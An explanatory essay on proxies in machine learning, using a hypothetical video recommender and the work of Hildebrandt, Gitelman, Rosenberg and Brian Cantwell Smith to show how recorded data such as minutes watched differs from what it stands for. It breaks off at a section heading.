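# Proxies and the phenomena they stand for in machine learning: why data is not what it represents

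## What is a proxy in a machine-learning system?

A proxy is a measurable variable used in place of something that nobody measures directly, called the phenomenon. In machine learning, a program derives a rule from recorded examples instead of following one that developers wrote by hand. The program can use only machine-readable data, and much of what people want from such systems is not available in that form. No instrument registers whether a viewer enjoyed a film or how badly a patient needs care. Developers therefore choose something they can record, such as clicks as a proxy for enjoyment or hospital bills as a proxy for need.

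The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt bases an argument on this distinction, with recommender systems (software that selects and orders items for a user) as her main example. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt (2022) grants that nobody could navigate the amount of information now available without such systems, and that the people who build them probably recognize a proxy when they see one. She objects to a habit of thought that reverses the relation, treating the click as real and "liking" as a vague name for it. Evaluating this objection requires knowing where a system uses proxies, and clicks are only one of them.

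### Stand-ins outside computing

Proxies are much older than computers. *Proxies* (Mulvin, 2021), a history of stand-ins by a media scholar at the London School of Economics, covers the people who clean reference kilograms, the women who posed for test images and the actors who play patients for medical students. Statisticians follow the price of a basket of goods because they cannot follow everyone's shopping, and car makers crash dummies because they cannot crash people. In an interview, LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dylan Mulvin on Proxies* (2021), Mulvin calls such things "necessary forms of make-believe". He means that we need them and that they still differ from what they represent. The basket misses quality of life, and the body used as the model for crash-test dummies has been linked to higher mortality among people who do not resemble it, including most women. Mulvin wants people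 to look harder at who chose a stand-in and to ask for a better one where it fails, but he does not conclude that they should stop using baskets or dummies.

Mulvin's sense of "proxy" is broader than the one that matters for machine learning. It covers people, places and things as well as variables, and it includes objects that set a standard. Mulvin reports in *The Proxies That Shape Real Life, From Yodaville to the Golden Tagliatella* that the Bologna Chamber of Commerce displays a "Golden Tagliatella", which sets the correct width of the cooked pasta at 8 millimetres. Because the golden ribbon defines the correct width, it cannot be inaccurate. A crash-test dummy stands for real bodies in real crashes and may fail to resemble them, and a click that stands for liking can be inaccurate in the same way.

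### How a model learns from records

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the answers. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a parole board that hopes to release prisoners who will not reoffend. An actuary gathers records of people the board released in the past. Each record has features, the input variables the model will use to predict, such as age, sex and education, which the board could know before deciding. Each record also has a label, which is that person's value for the target, the variable the model will predict. Here the label is whether a court convicted the person again within five years.

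A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts the label from the features. It usually does this by making a prediction for each record, comparing it with the label, and adjusting the numbers in the rule to reduce the total error. It repeats these steps many times. The finished rule is the model, which developers test on records they held back from training. They treat the labels as the correct answers in both training and testing, and call them ground truth.

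As Tschantz points out, the actuary's data cannot include who reoffended, because some offenders never get caught and courts convict some innocent people. The actuary therefore uses reconviction as a proxy for reoffending. A model that matched every label would predict convictions perfectly, but offences only as well as the courts detect them.

Tschantz mentions this substitution to set it aside, because writers on discrimination use "proxy" in a different sense. Suppose a bank removes race from the features of a lending model but leaves in the postcode. Where people of different races live in different districts, the postcode carries much of the same information, and lawyers and computer scientists call it a proxy for race. Nobody picked the postcode to measure race, and the complaint is that it stands in for race too well, whereas the complaint about reconviction is that it may be a poor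 measure of reoffending. Even within discrimination law, the word has no settled meaning. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts the existing accounts by whether they rest on a statistical link, on a history of injustice that explains the link, or on the intention of whoever uses the trait. She argues that one cannot choose among them without first saying what discrimination is, and that a definition of "proxy" made for one context need not suit another. Hildebrandt's argument is about proxies in the measurement sense, as reconviction is for reoffending.

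### How a recommender learns from other people

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which relies on patterns in who consumed what and needs no description of the items. If two viewers have watched nearly the same forty programmes, and one has also watched a forty-first, that programme is a reasonable suggestion for the other.

The influential 2008 paper *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, describes a television recommender built from viewing records, without any ratings. For each viewer and show, r is the amount watched, measured in full showings, so 0.7 means 70 per cent of one showing. Two other numbers are derived from r. The "preference", p, is 1 if the viewer watched any of the show and 0 if not. The confidence in that preference, c, is 1 + 40r. A viewer who saw 70 per cent of a show gets p = 1 with confidence 29, and one who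 saw it twice gets p = 1 with confidence 81. A viewer who never saw it gets p = 0 with confidence only 1, because she may never have heard of it.

The program then gives every viewer a list of numbers x and every show a list y of the same length, typically between 20 and 200 entries. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written x·y, yields the predicted preference. Training looks for the lists that make this sum as small as possible over all pairs of viewer and show:

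Σ c(p − x·y)² + a penalty on large values in x and y

The squared term is the error, weighted by confidence, and the penalty keeps the model from fitting noise in the data. Each viewer gets a list of the shows with the highest predictions, and viewers with similar records get similar lists.

Hu and colleagues warn that a higher r does not mean the viewer likes something more, because someone may watch a beloved film once and a tolerable series every week, and a television may be on while the viewer is asleep. They therefore treat repetition as grounds for confidence and keep it separate from preference. Still, setting p = 1 treats watching as liking, and every later calculation uses that value.

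### A video service, from purpose to code

Following a single system from the beginning makes the remaining proxies easier to see. A hypothetical video service has 50,000 videos and a home page with room for twenty. Its founders' purpose is to help people find videos they like.

A computer can't work from that sentence directly, so the engineers have to turn the purpose into a task. Hildebrandt observes that the task is already a proxy for the "real" purpose, and adds that liking, needing and wanting are "already three very different concepts". For example, a subscriber named Ruth likes long documentaries about rivers, but at eleven at night she wants another episode of a quiz show. Her heating has failed, so she needs a short video on how to bleed a radiator. The catalogue has all of these, and the founders' sentence favoured the documentaries before any engineer had formalised anything,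 perhaps without the founders noticing. The engineers now define the task as scoring every video for each subscriber and showing the twenty with the highest scores. This task stands in for helping people find things, but it leaves out any help other than ranking, such as a decent search box.

The engineers decide that the number will mean minutes watched. This is the target, and it stands in for liking. The service can easily record it for every view, and Ruth does not have to do anything. But the radiator video solves her problem in three minutes and so counts for 3, while the quiz show that runs on as she washes up counts for 45. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) faced the same limitation with the system of a much larger service. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, they acknowledge that they rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction and instead model noisy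 signals from behaviour.

The service could ask viewers what they like by putting a thumbs-up button under each video and using the clicks as the target. Hildebrandt calls such a click "a very remote proxy" for actually liking something, because counting requires first deciding what to count. To find out how many people like long hair, a researcher must define both "liking" and "long hair", and "long hair" is the easier of the two. A service that uses the button chooses one reading of "like" that a machine can count, and loses the tacit understanding that people bring to the word. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, class thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as high-quality feedback. The two judgements are compatible because a deliberate click is good evidence compared with a log of what was on the screen, but still captures little of what a person may mean by liking a film. Hildebrandt does not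 try to measure how little, so "very remote" is her estimate.

Ruth herself enters the system as a row of features that stands in for her: an account 412 days old, a phone, the hour of the day, 310 minutes watched last week, and quiz shows making up 60 per cent of her last fifty views. The model returns the same prediction for any two subscribers with the same row, however different they are otherwise. If Ruth's son also uses her account, the row describes a household. Hildebrandt argues that somebody first has to turn an action into a discrete variable, and that calling a click or a view a real event that stands in for nothing hides this step.

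The engineers train the model on views from January to May and hold back those from June. They want to know what subscribers will watch next year, so they use a sample of past records to stand in for the future. This substitution is so routine that it is easy to overlook. Hildebrandt warns that "historical data is not necessarily a good proxy for future data". Ruth's radiator is working by spring, for example, so her earlier views may no longer predict what she will watch. New videos have no viewing history, which Hu and colleagues call the cold start problem. Hildebrandt goes further and maintains that, for human behaviour, it is wrong to assume that past and future data have similar distributions. That seems too strong as a blanket statement, since a service could predict nothing about June if May were no guide to it. Her argument rests on how people respond to being predicted, and ordinary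 changes in habits and catalogues do not establish her claim.

Finally, the founders ask whether the system works, and the engineers answer with a test score. On the June records, the new model's predictions are off by six minutes on average, compared with eight for the old model. This score is a proxy for success at the original purpose, and it is the easiest of the proxies to read too much into. Suppose Ruth falls asleep ten minutes into a film and it plays for another eighty. The record shows 90 minutes watched. A model that predicts 90 has an error of zero, but it may have learned to pick films that people fall asleep to. The test compares predictions with minutes watched, so no score can show whether minutes watched were a good proxy for liking. Once the home page puts the films with the highest predictions first, the service is also trying to increase the minutes it predicts.

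### How developers settle on a target

The engineers in this story chose minutes watched because they already had that data, and interviews suggest that this is common. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose a target for something like the "authenticity" of a student's writing. In textbooks on measurement, you first decide what a concept such as mathematical proficiency means, then design a test for it and collect the scores. The interviewees mostly started with existing data and tried out targets until they found one that was good enough. Sometimes they swapped one outcome for another, combined several, or reused a target from earlier teams. Guerdan and colleagues call this *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials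 at hand. They mean it partly as praise, since the method turns up solutions that nobody would have planned.

The interviewees cared about construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it claims to measure, though they seldom used the term. They would still trade some of it for a simpler or cheaper system, more readily where they thought the stakes were low. Several were stricter about predictive performance. One would not proceed with a project unless the model reached 0.7 on a standard scale where guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ordering of cases earns 1. Guerdan and colleagues attribute the difference to convenience, because performance reduces to a single figure while validity requires an argument from several sorts of evidence. The study cannot show how widespread the pattern is, since its fifteen interviewees were recruited through the researchers' own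 networks and none were chosen for work on recommenders. But the explanation does not depend on the sector, and the video service's six minutes are also a single figure of this kind.

One of the fifteen had run into the consequences on a team building a tool to score school essays from one to six. The team adopted the evaluation metric most prominent in the research literature. The model that did better on that metric gave out twos, threes, fours and fives, but never a six. Some students would not accept this and wrote thirty, forty or even sixty attempts at the same essay.

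## Why is data not simply given by the world?

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists who mostly began with the data they had and then looked for a target they could get from it. Working this way makes data look like a raw material, with judgement entering only when somebody decides what to make of it. The word "data" encourages this view. It is Latin for "things given", and the writers who brought it into English meant things that people grant one another in an argument, but a modern reader easily takes it to mean things given by the world.

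### Things granted for the sake of argument

Daniel Rosenberg, a historian at the University of Oregon, traced the word "data" through the eighteenth century in a chapter of Lisa Gitelman's collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013). He begins by noting that "fact" comes from the Latin verb for doing, "evidence" from the verb for seeing and "data" from the verb for giving. A claim that turns out to be false is no longer a fact. But data is whatever the parties to an argument agree to start from, so it need not be true. As Rosenberg puts it, "False data is data nonetheless." If a geometry problem gives one side of a triangle as 3 centimetres, that length is a datum even if nobody ever draws the triangle.

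In the oldest English example in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, from 1646, the theologian Henry Hammond wrote of "a heap of data", meaning propositions about prayer and liturgy that readers were to accept for the sake of argument. More than a century later, the inventor Temple Henry Croker could still write "Till Experimental Philosophy was introduced, All Science was founded upon Data" as a criticism. Rosenberg (2018), in *Data as Word*, explains that Croker's "data" were the unproved principles that builders of grand systems asked their readers to grant. Croker thought experiments had replaced data with facts.

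During the eighteenth century, the word "data" went from meaning the premises of an inquiry to meaning its results. By 1775 Benjamin Franklin was using it much as we do. He wrote that Britain had spent three million pounds to kill 150 Americans in that year's campaign, or £20,000 each, while 60,000 children had been born in America. "From these data" a mathematical friend could work out the time and expense of killing everyone there. Rosenberg's counts show the same change on a larger scale. At the start of the century, about 70 per cent of the books that used the word dealt with mathematics or theology. By the end, the share was about 20 per cent, and medicine, finance and geography had become more typical.

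Rosenberg thinks that the word kept its meaning through all this, but that people changed what they would agree to take as given. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1778 supports him by defining data as quantities taken for granted "for the sake of the present calculation", without asking for immediate proof. An engineer who treats minutes watched as ground truth does the same. Her numbers come from a log and Hammond's propositions came from the Church, but in both cases somebody has agreed not to question them for now.

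### Deciding what to record

Gitelman, a media historian, wrote the introduction to the collection with the literary scholar Virginia Jackson. They look at an earlier stage than Rosenberg does, before anyone argues from the data. They argue that some interpretation has to come before collection, although people commonly speak of it as the last step, after data are collected, entered, compiled, stored, processed and mined. "Data need to be imagined *as* data to exist and function as such," they write. Whoever collects data has already decided what is worth collecting and in what units.

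"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron describes data as imagined, in the sense that people have to mark them off from the world, not that they make them up. It compares data to events in history. Time is continuous, and a historian who writes of the outbreak of a war has marked off one stretch of it as an event. The fighting was real, but somebody had to decide where the outbreak began and ended. In the same collection, David Ribes and Steven Jackson find similar complications even in a job as simple as taking water samples from streams. An ecologist has to decide that a bottle filled at a particular bend, depth and time will stand for the stream.

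Gitelman and Jackson describe data as abstract and aggregative, among other properties. Data is abstract in that it leaves out most of a thing so that people can store and manipulate what remains. It is aggregative in that it accumulates in sets of separate entries of the same kind. One record of one person watching one programme is of little use to a recommender, but a million records with the same columns allow comparison.

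Collecting data involves classifying it, because somebody has to make the entries alike. Gitelman and Jackson compare this to sorting a huge stack of paperwork into bins. Halfway through, you start to suspect you need different bins. Some papers belong in several, and you probably end up with a bin marked "miscellaneous". Someone who later sees only the labelled bins can't know about these doubts. Gitelman and Jackson conclude that reducing phenomena to data tends to hide ambiguity and conflict, which people who work with the finished dataset are badly placed to notice.

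### Counting needs a rule about what counts

In *On Qualculation, Agency And Otherness* (2003), the sociologists Michel Callon and John Law apply a similar idea to calculation, which they divide into three stages. First, someone detaches things from their surroundings and puts them in a single space, such as a spreadsheet, a supermarket shelf or a court of law. Then someone manipulates them, by adding, ranking or weighing one against another. Finally, this produces a result, such as a sum or a verdict. Things must qualify for inclusion before any of this can start. To emphasize this step, Callon and Law use the word "qualculation", which they borrow from their colleague Franck Cochoy.

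Callon and Law define calculation broadly enough to include qualitative judgement as well as arithmetic, and they spend most of the paper on how people keep some activities, such as Quaker worship, free of it. Hildebrandt draws on them for the point behind her example of long hair. In the slides for a talk on AI in finance, Hildebrandt (2022, *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architecture*) states that qualification "necessarily precedes quantification". Elsewhere she gives the example of counting all the cups in a building. The person counting must first decide whether to include small glasses that people drink espresso from, or a cup that people use only for soup.

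Suppose the building holds 40 mugs, 12 espresso glasses and 6 soup cups. Someone buying a dishwasher needs to count all 58 items, someone planning a coffee break needs to count the 52 mugs and espresso glasses, and someone replacing the mugs needs to count only those 40. Two careful assistants who follow the same rule for what counts as a cup will get the same number, so the count is not arbitrary. But the rule ties the number to one purpose, and a person who finds "cups: 52" in a file a year later may not know which.

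Callon and Law make a slightly stronger claim than the example of the cups supports. Law remarks that the objects in a calculation do not exist beforehand in the required form, and are "made into a shape that fits". The claim is strange for a mug, which counting does not change, but more plausible for a "view" of a video, which did not exist until services defined it.

### How an evening becomes a row

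Ruth, the subscriber to the hypothetical video service, turns on her television at 20:00 on a Tuesday. She and her son scroll through the home page for seven minutes. She lingers over a film about the Danube, and he groans. At 20:07 they start a thriller that her sister recommended, and after ninety seconds they agree it is dreadful. At 20:10 her son picks a quiz show, and they shout answers at the screen. At 20:22 her sister calls. Ruth mutes the television, takes the call in the hall and returns twelve minutes later. The episode ends at 20:52, and they turn off the television.

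By the next morning the service has this record of the evening:

| Account | Video | Started | Device | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20417 | 3386 | Tuesday 20:10 | Television | 42 |

Most of the evening goes unrecorded because the app can register only what happens within the app. It receives presses on the remote control and tracks which video is playing. It cannot detect the son, the groan or the telephone. It doesn't record the silence either, because the mute button acts on the television, not the app.

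The engineers then decide which of the events the app can register should be sent to the company's computers. Sending and storing everything would cost money, so the app reports only when a video starts and stops, with one signal a minute in between. It therefore doesn't report the seven minutes of scrolling that showed Ruth's interest in the Danube.

The engineers next decide what counts as a view. They set the minimum at two minutes so that pressing the wrong button does not count as a choice. The rule also deletes the thriller, which played for only ninety seconds, so the data set has no record of the clearest judgement anybody made all evening.

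The remaining data has to fit the table's columns. There is a column for the account but none for the people in the room, so the son's choice is recorded as Ruth's. The "minutes" column shows 42 because the player ran for 42 minutes, although Ruth was in the room for 30 of them.

Later, another program combines this row with her others and calculates what share of her viewing goes to quiz shows. Nobody can reconstruct the evening from that percentage, or tell an episode she enjoyed from one that played while she was in the hall.

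Nobody in this story falsified anything, and there was a sensible reason for every step. The row correctly records what the player did. It is misleading only when somebody reads the 42 as time that Ruth spent watching, or as a measure of how much she liked the show. A real service may well log more, including scrolling and pauses over a title. That would recover some of the lost information, but it would also require new decisions, such as how long a person must pause over a title before it counts as interest.

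### What the row is evidence for

The philosophers of science James Bogen and James Woodward separate data from what it stands for differently. Their example in "Saving the Phenomena" (1988) is the melting point of lead. A chemist melts several samples and gets readings of, say, 326.9, 327.4, 328.1 and 327.6 degrees Celsius. These readings are data, and each depends on the particular sample, the instrument and when the chemist looked. The chemist uses their mean, 327.5, which the thermometer never showed, to estimate a phenomenon, the temperature at which lead melts in any laboratory. A theory of metals should explain why lead melts at about that temperature, but doesn't need to explain why one of the readings was 328.1.

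Averaging readings to estimate a melting point assumes that the errors have many small, unrelated causes that push the readings up about as often as down, so that they mostly cancel out. The errors in Ruth's rows mostly go in one direction, because playback adds minutes when she is distracted or out of the room, and few errors subtract any. Averaging a thousand evenings would give a very steady figure for how long the player runs, but it would still overstate how long she watches.

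Gitelman and Jackson use the word "phenomena" differently, to mean the continuous flow of experience from which people pick out data, "an otherwise undifferentiated blur". The two pictures suit different cases. Bogen and Woodward's fits the melting point of lead better, since lead melted at the same temperature before there were thermometers. Gitelman and Jackson's fits the evening on the sofa, which had no natural divisions into views. But a critic of proxies needs something like Bogen and Woodward's picture, because the complaint that minutes misrepresent what Ruth likes assumes that there is some truth about what she likes. That truth may be less stable than a melting point, and may change with the hour and the company, but it can't be wholly undifferentiated.

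Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher who has studied how biologists share results through databases, argues that an object counts as data when people keep it and pass it around as possible evidence for some claim, and that the claim may change as the object circulates. Bogen and Woodward also treat data as evidence, but they tie each reading closely to the experiment that produced it. A case from Gitelman's collection fits Leonelli's account. Slave owners in the American South placed newspaper advertisements to recover people who had escaped, and the Grimké sisters, who campaigned for abolition, gathered these advertisements as data on the horrors of slavery. Astronomers have similarly used classical authors' descriptions of eclipses, written for other purposes, to work out a constant of the Moon's motion.

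On this view, we can't sensibly ask whether Ruth's row is good data until someone says what it is evidence for. If the quiz show's producers charge by the minute streamed, 42 is the right figure and her telephone call is irrelevant. The same is true for an engineer working out how much network capacity the service needs on a Tuesday. But the same row is only weak evidence for a model of Ruth's taste.

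These accounts disagree about when the row becomes data. Gitelman and Jackson can call it data as soon as it exists, since the engineers imagined it as data when they designed the columns. Leonelli can agree if the company keeps the row expecting to use it as evidence. In the older sense that Rosenberg describes, it becomes data only when somebody reasons from it. *Culture, Theory, Data*, an essay about data in the humanities, combines his view with Gitelman and Jackson's. On its account, people construct the numbers, which become data once somebody provisionally takes them as given in an argument.

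In practice, the accounts differ in where they lead a critic to look, and this matters more than which one keeps the label. The two-minute rule is part of the record's design, and anyone can find it by asking how the company collects its data. The decision to treat minutes as a measure of liking may be made years later, in another department, and inspecting the logging software would never reveal it.

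### What the word "trace" adds

A log row is a trace, which is a mark that an event causes, as a boot causes a footprint. If the player had not run, there would be no row, so the row is not a kind of opinion, even though imagining and granting are involved. A trace need not resemble the event, and the number 42 does not resemble an evening. It also preserves only some information about the event, just as a footprint may show the size of the boot but not why the walker was out.

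Reasoning from a trace means inferring a cause from its effect, but different causes can leave the same trace. The row would have been identical if Ruth had loved the programme, if her son had watched it alone, or if the television had been on with no one watching.

Social scientists who study platform logs often call them "digital trace data". The historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger separates the two terms, using "trace" for the mark that an experiment leaves and "data" for what researchers make of the mark so that they can store it and compare it with others. In his vocabulary, the signals that the app sends each minute are traces, and the row is data. Gitelman and Jackson don't use the word "trace" in their introduction, but they discuss a good example of one, the photograph. William Henry Fox Talbot called his book of early photographs *The Pencil of Nature*, as if light had done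 the drawing unaided. Light does cause the image, but a photographer still has to choose where to stand and when to press the shutter. A photograph, like a log row, is therefore both a trace and the product of somebody's choices.

In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt writes that data is not the same as "what it represents, simulates, traces or signals". She does not distinguish these four verbs, and may not need to for her purpose, but the difference between tracing and representing is useful. A trace requires only a cause, so Ruth's row is a trace of playback whatever anyone thinks about it. It represents her liking only because engineers decided to use it that way, a decision they could reverse.

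Hildebrandt credits this sentence to both Gitelman and the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Gitelman and Jackson examine how people make data and how the choices involved become hard to see afterward. Smith thinks the world is richer than any description of it, so even data collected with perfect care would leave something out. One could accept either argument and reject the other. Neither argument alone establishes that a click or a minute is a poor proxy for liking.

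### Is "all data is cooked" a truism?

If every data set is the product of somebody's choices, that fact alone can't tell anyone which data sets to distrust. The thermometer readings are as "cooked" as Ruth's row, yet chemists have good reason to rely on them. Gitelman and Jackson call their point a truism and doubt that anyone could disagree with it. They suggest that the phrase "raw data" is like "jumbo shrimp", which contradicts itself but doesn't deter buyers. They add that their critique does not make objectivity bad or mythical, and that they want to know what people have meant by objectivity at different times. Their argument doesn't support dismissing a data set merely because somebody made it.

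Processing can improve data, as Rosenberg's own research shows. He searched a database of some 136,000 eighteenth-century titles for the word "data", and the software reported it in 10,545 of them. Most of the hits were the Latin word. Others were scanning errors, and one was the name of a giant, King Data. Rosenberg checked the hits individually and kept about 2,300. In the unsorted totals, the decline of Latin had largely cancelled out the rise of the English word. After sorting, the rise was clear, from 34 books in the first decade of the century to 885 in the last. He admits that he probably threw out too many hits, but the sorted list is still better for studying English usage.

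Careful preparation has limits, though, as another case in the collection shows. In a note on an 1884 photograph, Ann Fabian describes how scientists measured the capacity of human skulls, in some cases hoping to find differences between races. They had filled the skulls with beans, buckshot and sand, and they worried because no two men got the same result. With beans, for example, a measurer could always press in a few more. Late in the century they turned to water, which nobody can compress by hand. Water gave better, more objective measurements of how much a skull holds, but it did not show that a skull's capacity reveals anything about a race.

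Hildebrandt says that anyone who asks her for "the data that proves my point" has misunderstood the point. This is a fair defence of the general claim that data is not what it represents. No experiment could show that a row in a table is different from the evening it records, and none is necessary. But evidence does bear on the claim that minutes watched are a bad guide to what subscribers like, which could be true of one service and false of another. A company could, for example, ask people the next day what they thought of what they had watched, although their answers would be data too.

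The truism is more useful as a prompt to look for the choices behind the data and check their effects, which engineers would have no reason to do if they thought of the rows as raw. Ruth's row reflects at least three such choices. The app does not register muting, which inflates the recorded minutes. The two-minute rule leaves out the videos that people reject fastest. The single account column mixes the tastes of everyone in the house. Each choice is likely to cause errors in a particular direction, and the company could estimate how often they occur, perhaps by keeping the short views for a month or asking a sample of households who was in the room.

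## What does it take to tell a representation from the thing itself?

An engineer who checks Ruth's viewing record for errors knows that the record is distinct from the evening it describes. The recommender that learns from the record may be unable to tell them apart. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist who died in 2025, worked for four decades on what this distinction requires and whether a computer could make it. He started with the simpler problem that a program can do exactly what its designers specified and still be wrong about the world.

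### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth, which the designers had not predicted.

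Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether better software engineering could have prevented the false alarm. The American Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on program verification, a branch of computer science that aims to prove mathematically that a program is correct. Smith concluded that a proof would have made no difference, because it compares a program with its specification and not with the world.

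A verifier needs a specification, a formal statement of what the program should achieve. In Smith's example, a program must split a number C into two factors, and the specification allows any A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that her program meets it, tries 14, and gets 1 and 14 where she expected 2 and 7. She adds a rule that neither answer may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both proofs are valid, but they show only that the program agrees with the specification, which did not express what she wanted. Smith therefore thought that computer scientists should call this agreement "relative consistency" rather than correctness.

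A program and its specification also share a model, a simplified account of the part of the world they deal with. Some traffic lights, for example, rely on metal detectors under the road and on an estimate of how long a vehicle takes to cross. Bicycles often contain too little iron to set off the detectors, and Smith once saw the cross-traffic get a green light while a tractor was still halfway across. A verifier could prove that the software for those lights meets its specification, because both assume vehicles of a certain kind. The proof would cover the program's relation to the model, but not the model's relation to the road. Smith observed that nobody had a theory of that second relation. The model at Thule left out the moon, so a specification written in its terms would have done so too. Simulations have the same weakness, because designers build them from the same model.

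The test that Ruth's video service runs on its June records has this structure, and its model includes the assumption that minutes stand for liking. Smith also describes how such assumptions can accumulate without anyone choosing them all. Suppose the people want peace. The president takes that to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons, and the weapons designers ask for systems that monitor radar. Several steps later, a technician is writing a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. Smith asks whose intention counts if "correct" means "as intended".

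Smith accepts that we need models. Every act of categorizing does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject, but anyone who refused to ignore anything would be too overwhelmed to act. An action, however, affects the whole subject, including whatever the model left out. A doctor who works out a dose from a patient's weight injects the drug into the whole patient. This makes action risky, but it is also how people discover that a model is bad. If a robot arm reaches for a wheel and closes on empty air, the wheel was not where the robot's internal map placed it. Smith says that learning from such a failure requires adequate senses, the ability to assess what they deliver, the resources to revise one's ideas, and "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes", which an automatic system for launching nuclear missiles would not have.

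### Islands in Georgian Bay

The designers at Thule left an object off their list. In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), Smith asks how anyone comes to have objects to list in the first place. He calls this registration, which means finding the world intelligible as objects, properties and relations. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) quotes his description of a world of "stupefying detail and complexity", which people register so that they can speak, think and carry out their projects. Gitelman and Jackson make a similar point about data, but Smith applies it to all perception and thought, including seeing a cup on a table.

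Smith announced that he would steer between naive realism, on which the world comes already sorted into objects, and pure constructivism, on which people do all the sorting. Registration is therefore not supposed to be invention. *Cutting-Edge Equivocation*, a critical essay on intellectual manoeuvres of this kind, quotes the announcement as an especially self-conscious piece of "navigational finesse". Readers may well suspect that an author who promises a middle way wants to hold two incompatible views, but an example from Smith's later book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), makes his position easier to defend.

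*Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, in the London Review of Books, recounts Smith's comparison of a map of Georgian Bay in Ontario with an aerial photograph. The map shows a definite set of islands, while the photograph shows outcrops of every size, some barely breaking the surface and others joined just below it. The number of islands depends on how much detail one includes. The cups in a building are separate objects before anybody counts them, but two rocks that share a base under the water are one object or two depending on where one draws the line. The rocks exist however they are counted, and a boat can sink by hitting them.

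Smith refuses to call the word "island" vague because he thinks the difficulty comes from the bay itself. He writes that reality is "vastly richer and more detailed" than clear and distinct ideas can capture, in a passage the blogger Lucy Keer quotes in drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*. The London Review article describes the same problem in medicine. Designers of diagnostic software try hard to make doctors use standard words for symptoms, but sometimes there is no well-defined concept to name.

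The example also supports modern AI in one respect. Early researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols, as if the world were like the map. Neural networks start from something more like the photograph, such as millions of pixels, and find weak statistical patterns across them. Smith thought this was why they did better at tasks like recognizing images. So his view that the world is richer than our concepts does not by itself count against a recommender that describes Ruth with 200 numbers and no concepts. That recommender's weakness is its input, because it can find even subtle patterns only in rows that record 42 minutes and omit the groan.

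### The middle distance

Once people have registered an object, they have to keep track of it when they are out of contact with it. Smith illustrates this with an imaginary flower, which Keer discusses in drossbucket's *The middle distance* (2019). In the popular story, an ordinary sunflower turns to follow the sun and stops when the sun goes behind a tree. Smith's "super-sunflower" keeps turning at a quarter of a degree per minute, so it is facing roughly the right way when the sun reappears. The ordinary flower only reacts to the sun, as the metal strip in a thermostat reacts to heat, whereas the super-sunflower stays coordinated with the sun even while the sun has no effect on it. Smith regards this coordination as the forerunner of meaning.

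He locates representation in a "middle distance" between two extremes. In a world of interlocking gears, every part would move with every other, so no part could usefully stand for another. In a world of drifting particles that never interacted, nothing would be coordinated with anything else. A representation must be able to move separately from what it represents but still be connected enough to match it.

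Error checking is a practical case. A computer stores a string of 32 ones and zeros together with a count of the ones, say 19. If a cosmic ray flips one bit, the string will contain 18 or 20 ones while the stored count remains 19, and a program that compares the two can report a fault. The check works because the count was right to begin with and did not change along with the string. If the count were updated to match every change in the string, the two would always agree and comparing them could not reveal an error.

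The same condition applies to proxies. Engineers who train and test a recommender only on minutes are like someone who recalculates the count whenever the string changes. Ruth's answer to a question the next morning would be more like the stored count, because it could disagree with the minutes.

Smith concedes that these examples are too simple to involve much meaning, and Keer finds that Smith stops giving concrete cases just when he explains what else is necessary. A mismatch in the error check shows that something has changed, but the check can't determine whether the string or the count is wrong, so somebody has to decide which one to trust.

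### The swapped USB stick

Smith argues that telling a representation from the thing itself takes an attitude he calls deference. A thinker who defers knows that when a representation doesn't match the world, the world takes precedence. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of a machine that lacks deference. Someone clicks a button to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer carries out the command, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the new one.

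The computer has obeyed the command, but Smith complains that it cannot distinguish a particular stick from the description "what is in the drive". When the file is copied, the wrong stick fits that description as well as the right one did, and it need not affect the machine any differently. The woman who clicked the button meant her own stick, and if she heard about the swap, she would say the file was in the wrong place.

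The computer could read the stick's serial number, but it would then be tracking "the stick with this number" instead of "the stick in this slot", and the trickster could forge the number. A good enough forgery would fool the woman too, so she doesn't differ from the computer by always being right. On Smith's account, she can understand that she made a mistake because she takes herself to be dealing with one particular stick, whichever descriptions happen to fit it.

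In a draft of *Computational Reflections*, which MIT Press published posthumously in May 2026, Smith connects deference with the idea of error. Suppose a program that should list prime numbers prints "38". This is a mistake because thirty-eight is not prime. Inspecting the two printed characters would not reveal that, and in base eleven the same characters would stand for forty-one, which is prime. Whether the program has erred therefore depends on the number the characters represent, with which the machine cannot physically interact.

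Smith accuses computer scientists of losing sight of the difference between a representation and what it represents. A payroll program may contain a variable named for the highest-paid employee, which its programmer takes to refer to a person. In the official theories of programming languages, the variable refers to a location in memory, which Smith describes as the person's proxy inside the machine. If the program changes the figure in Robin's pay record from 5,000 to 4,000, such a theory can be used to describe the change in the number, but not to say that Robin earns less or what would make the change wrong, such as a contract that promises her 5,000. Smith adds that working programmers understand this difference well, and that the theory fails to describe what they know.

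### What would it mean for a machine to care?

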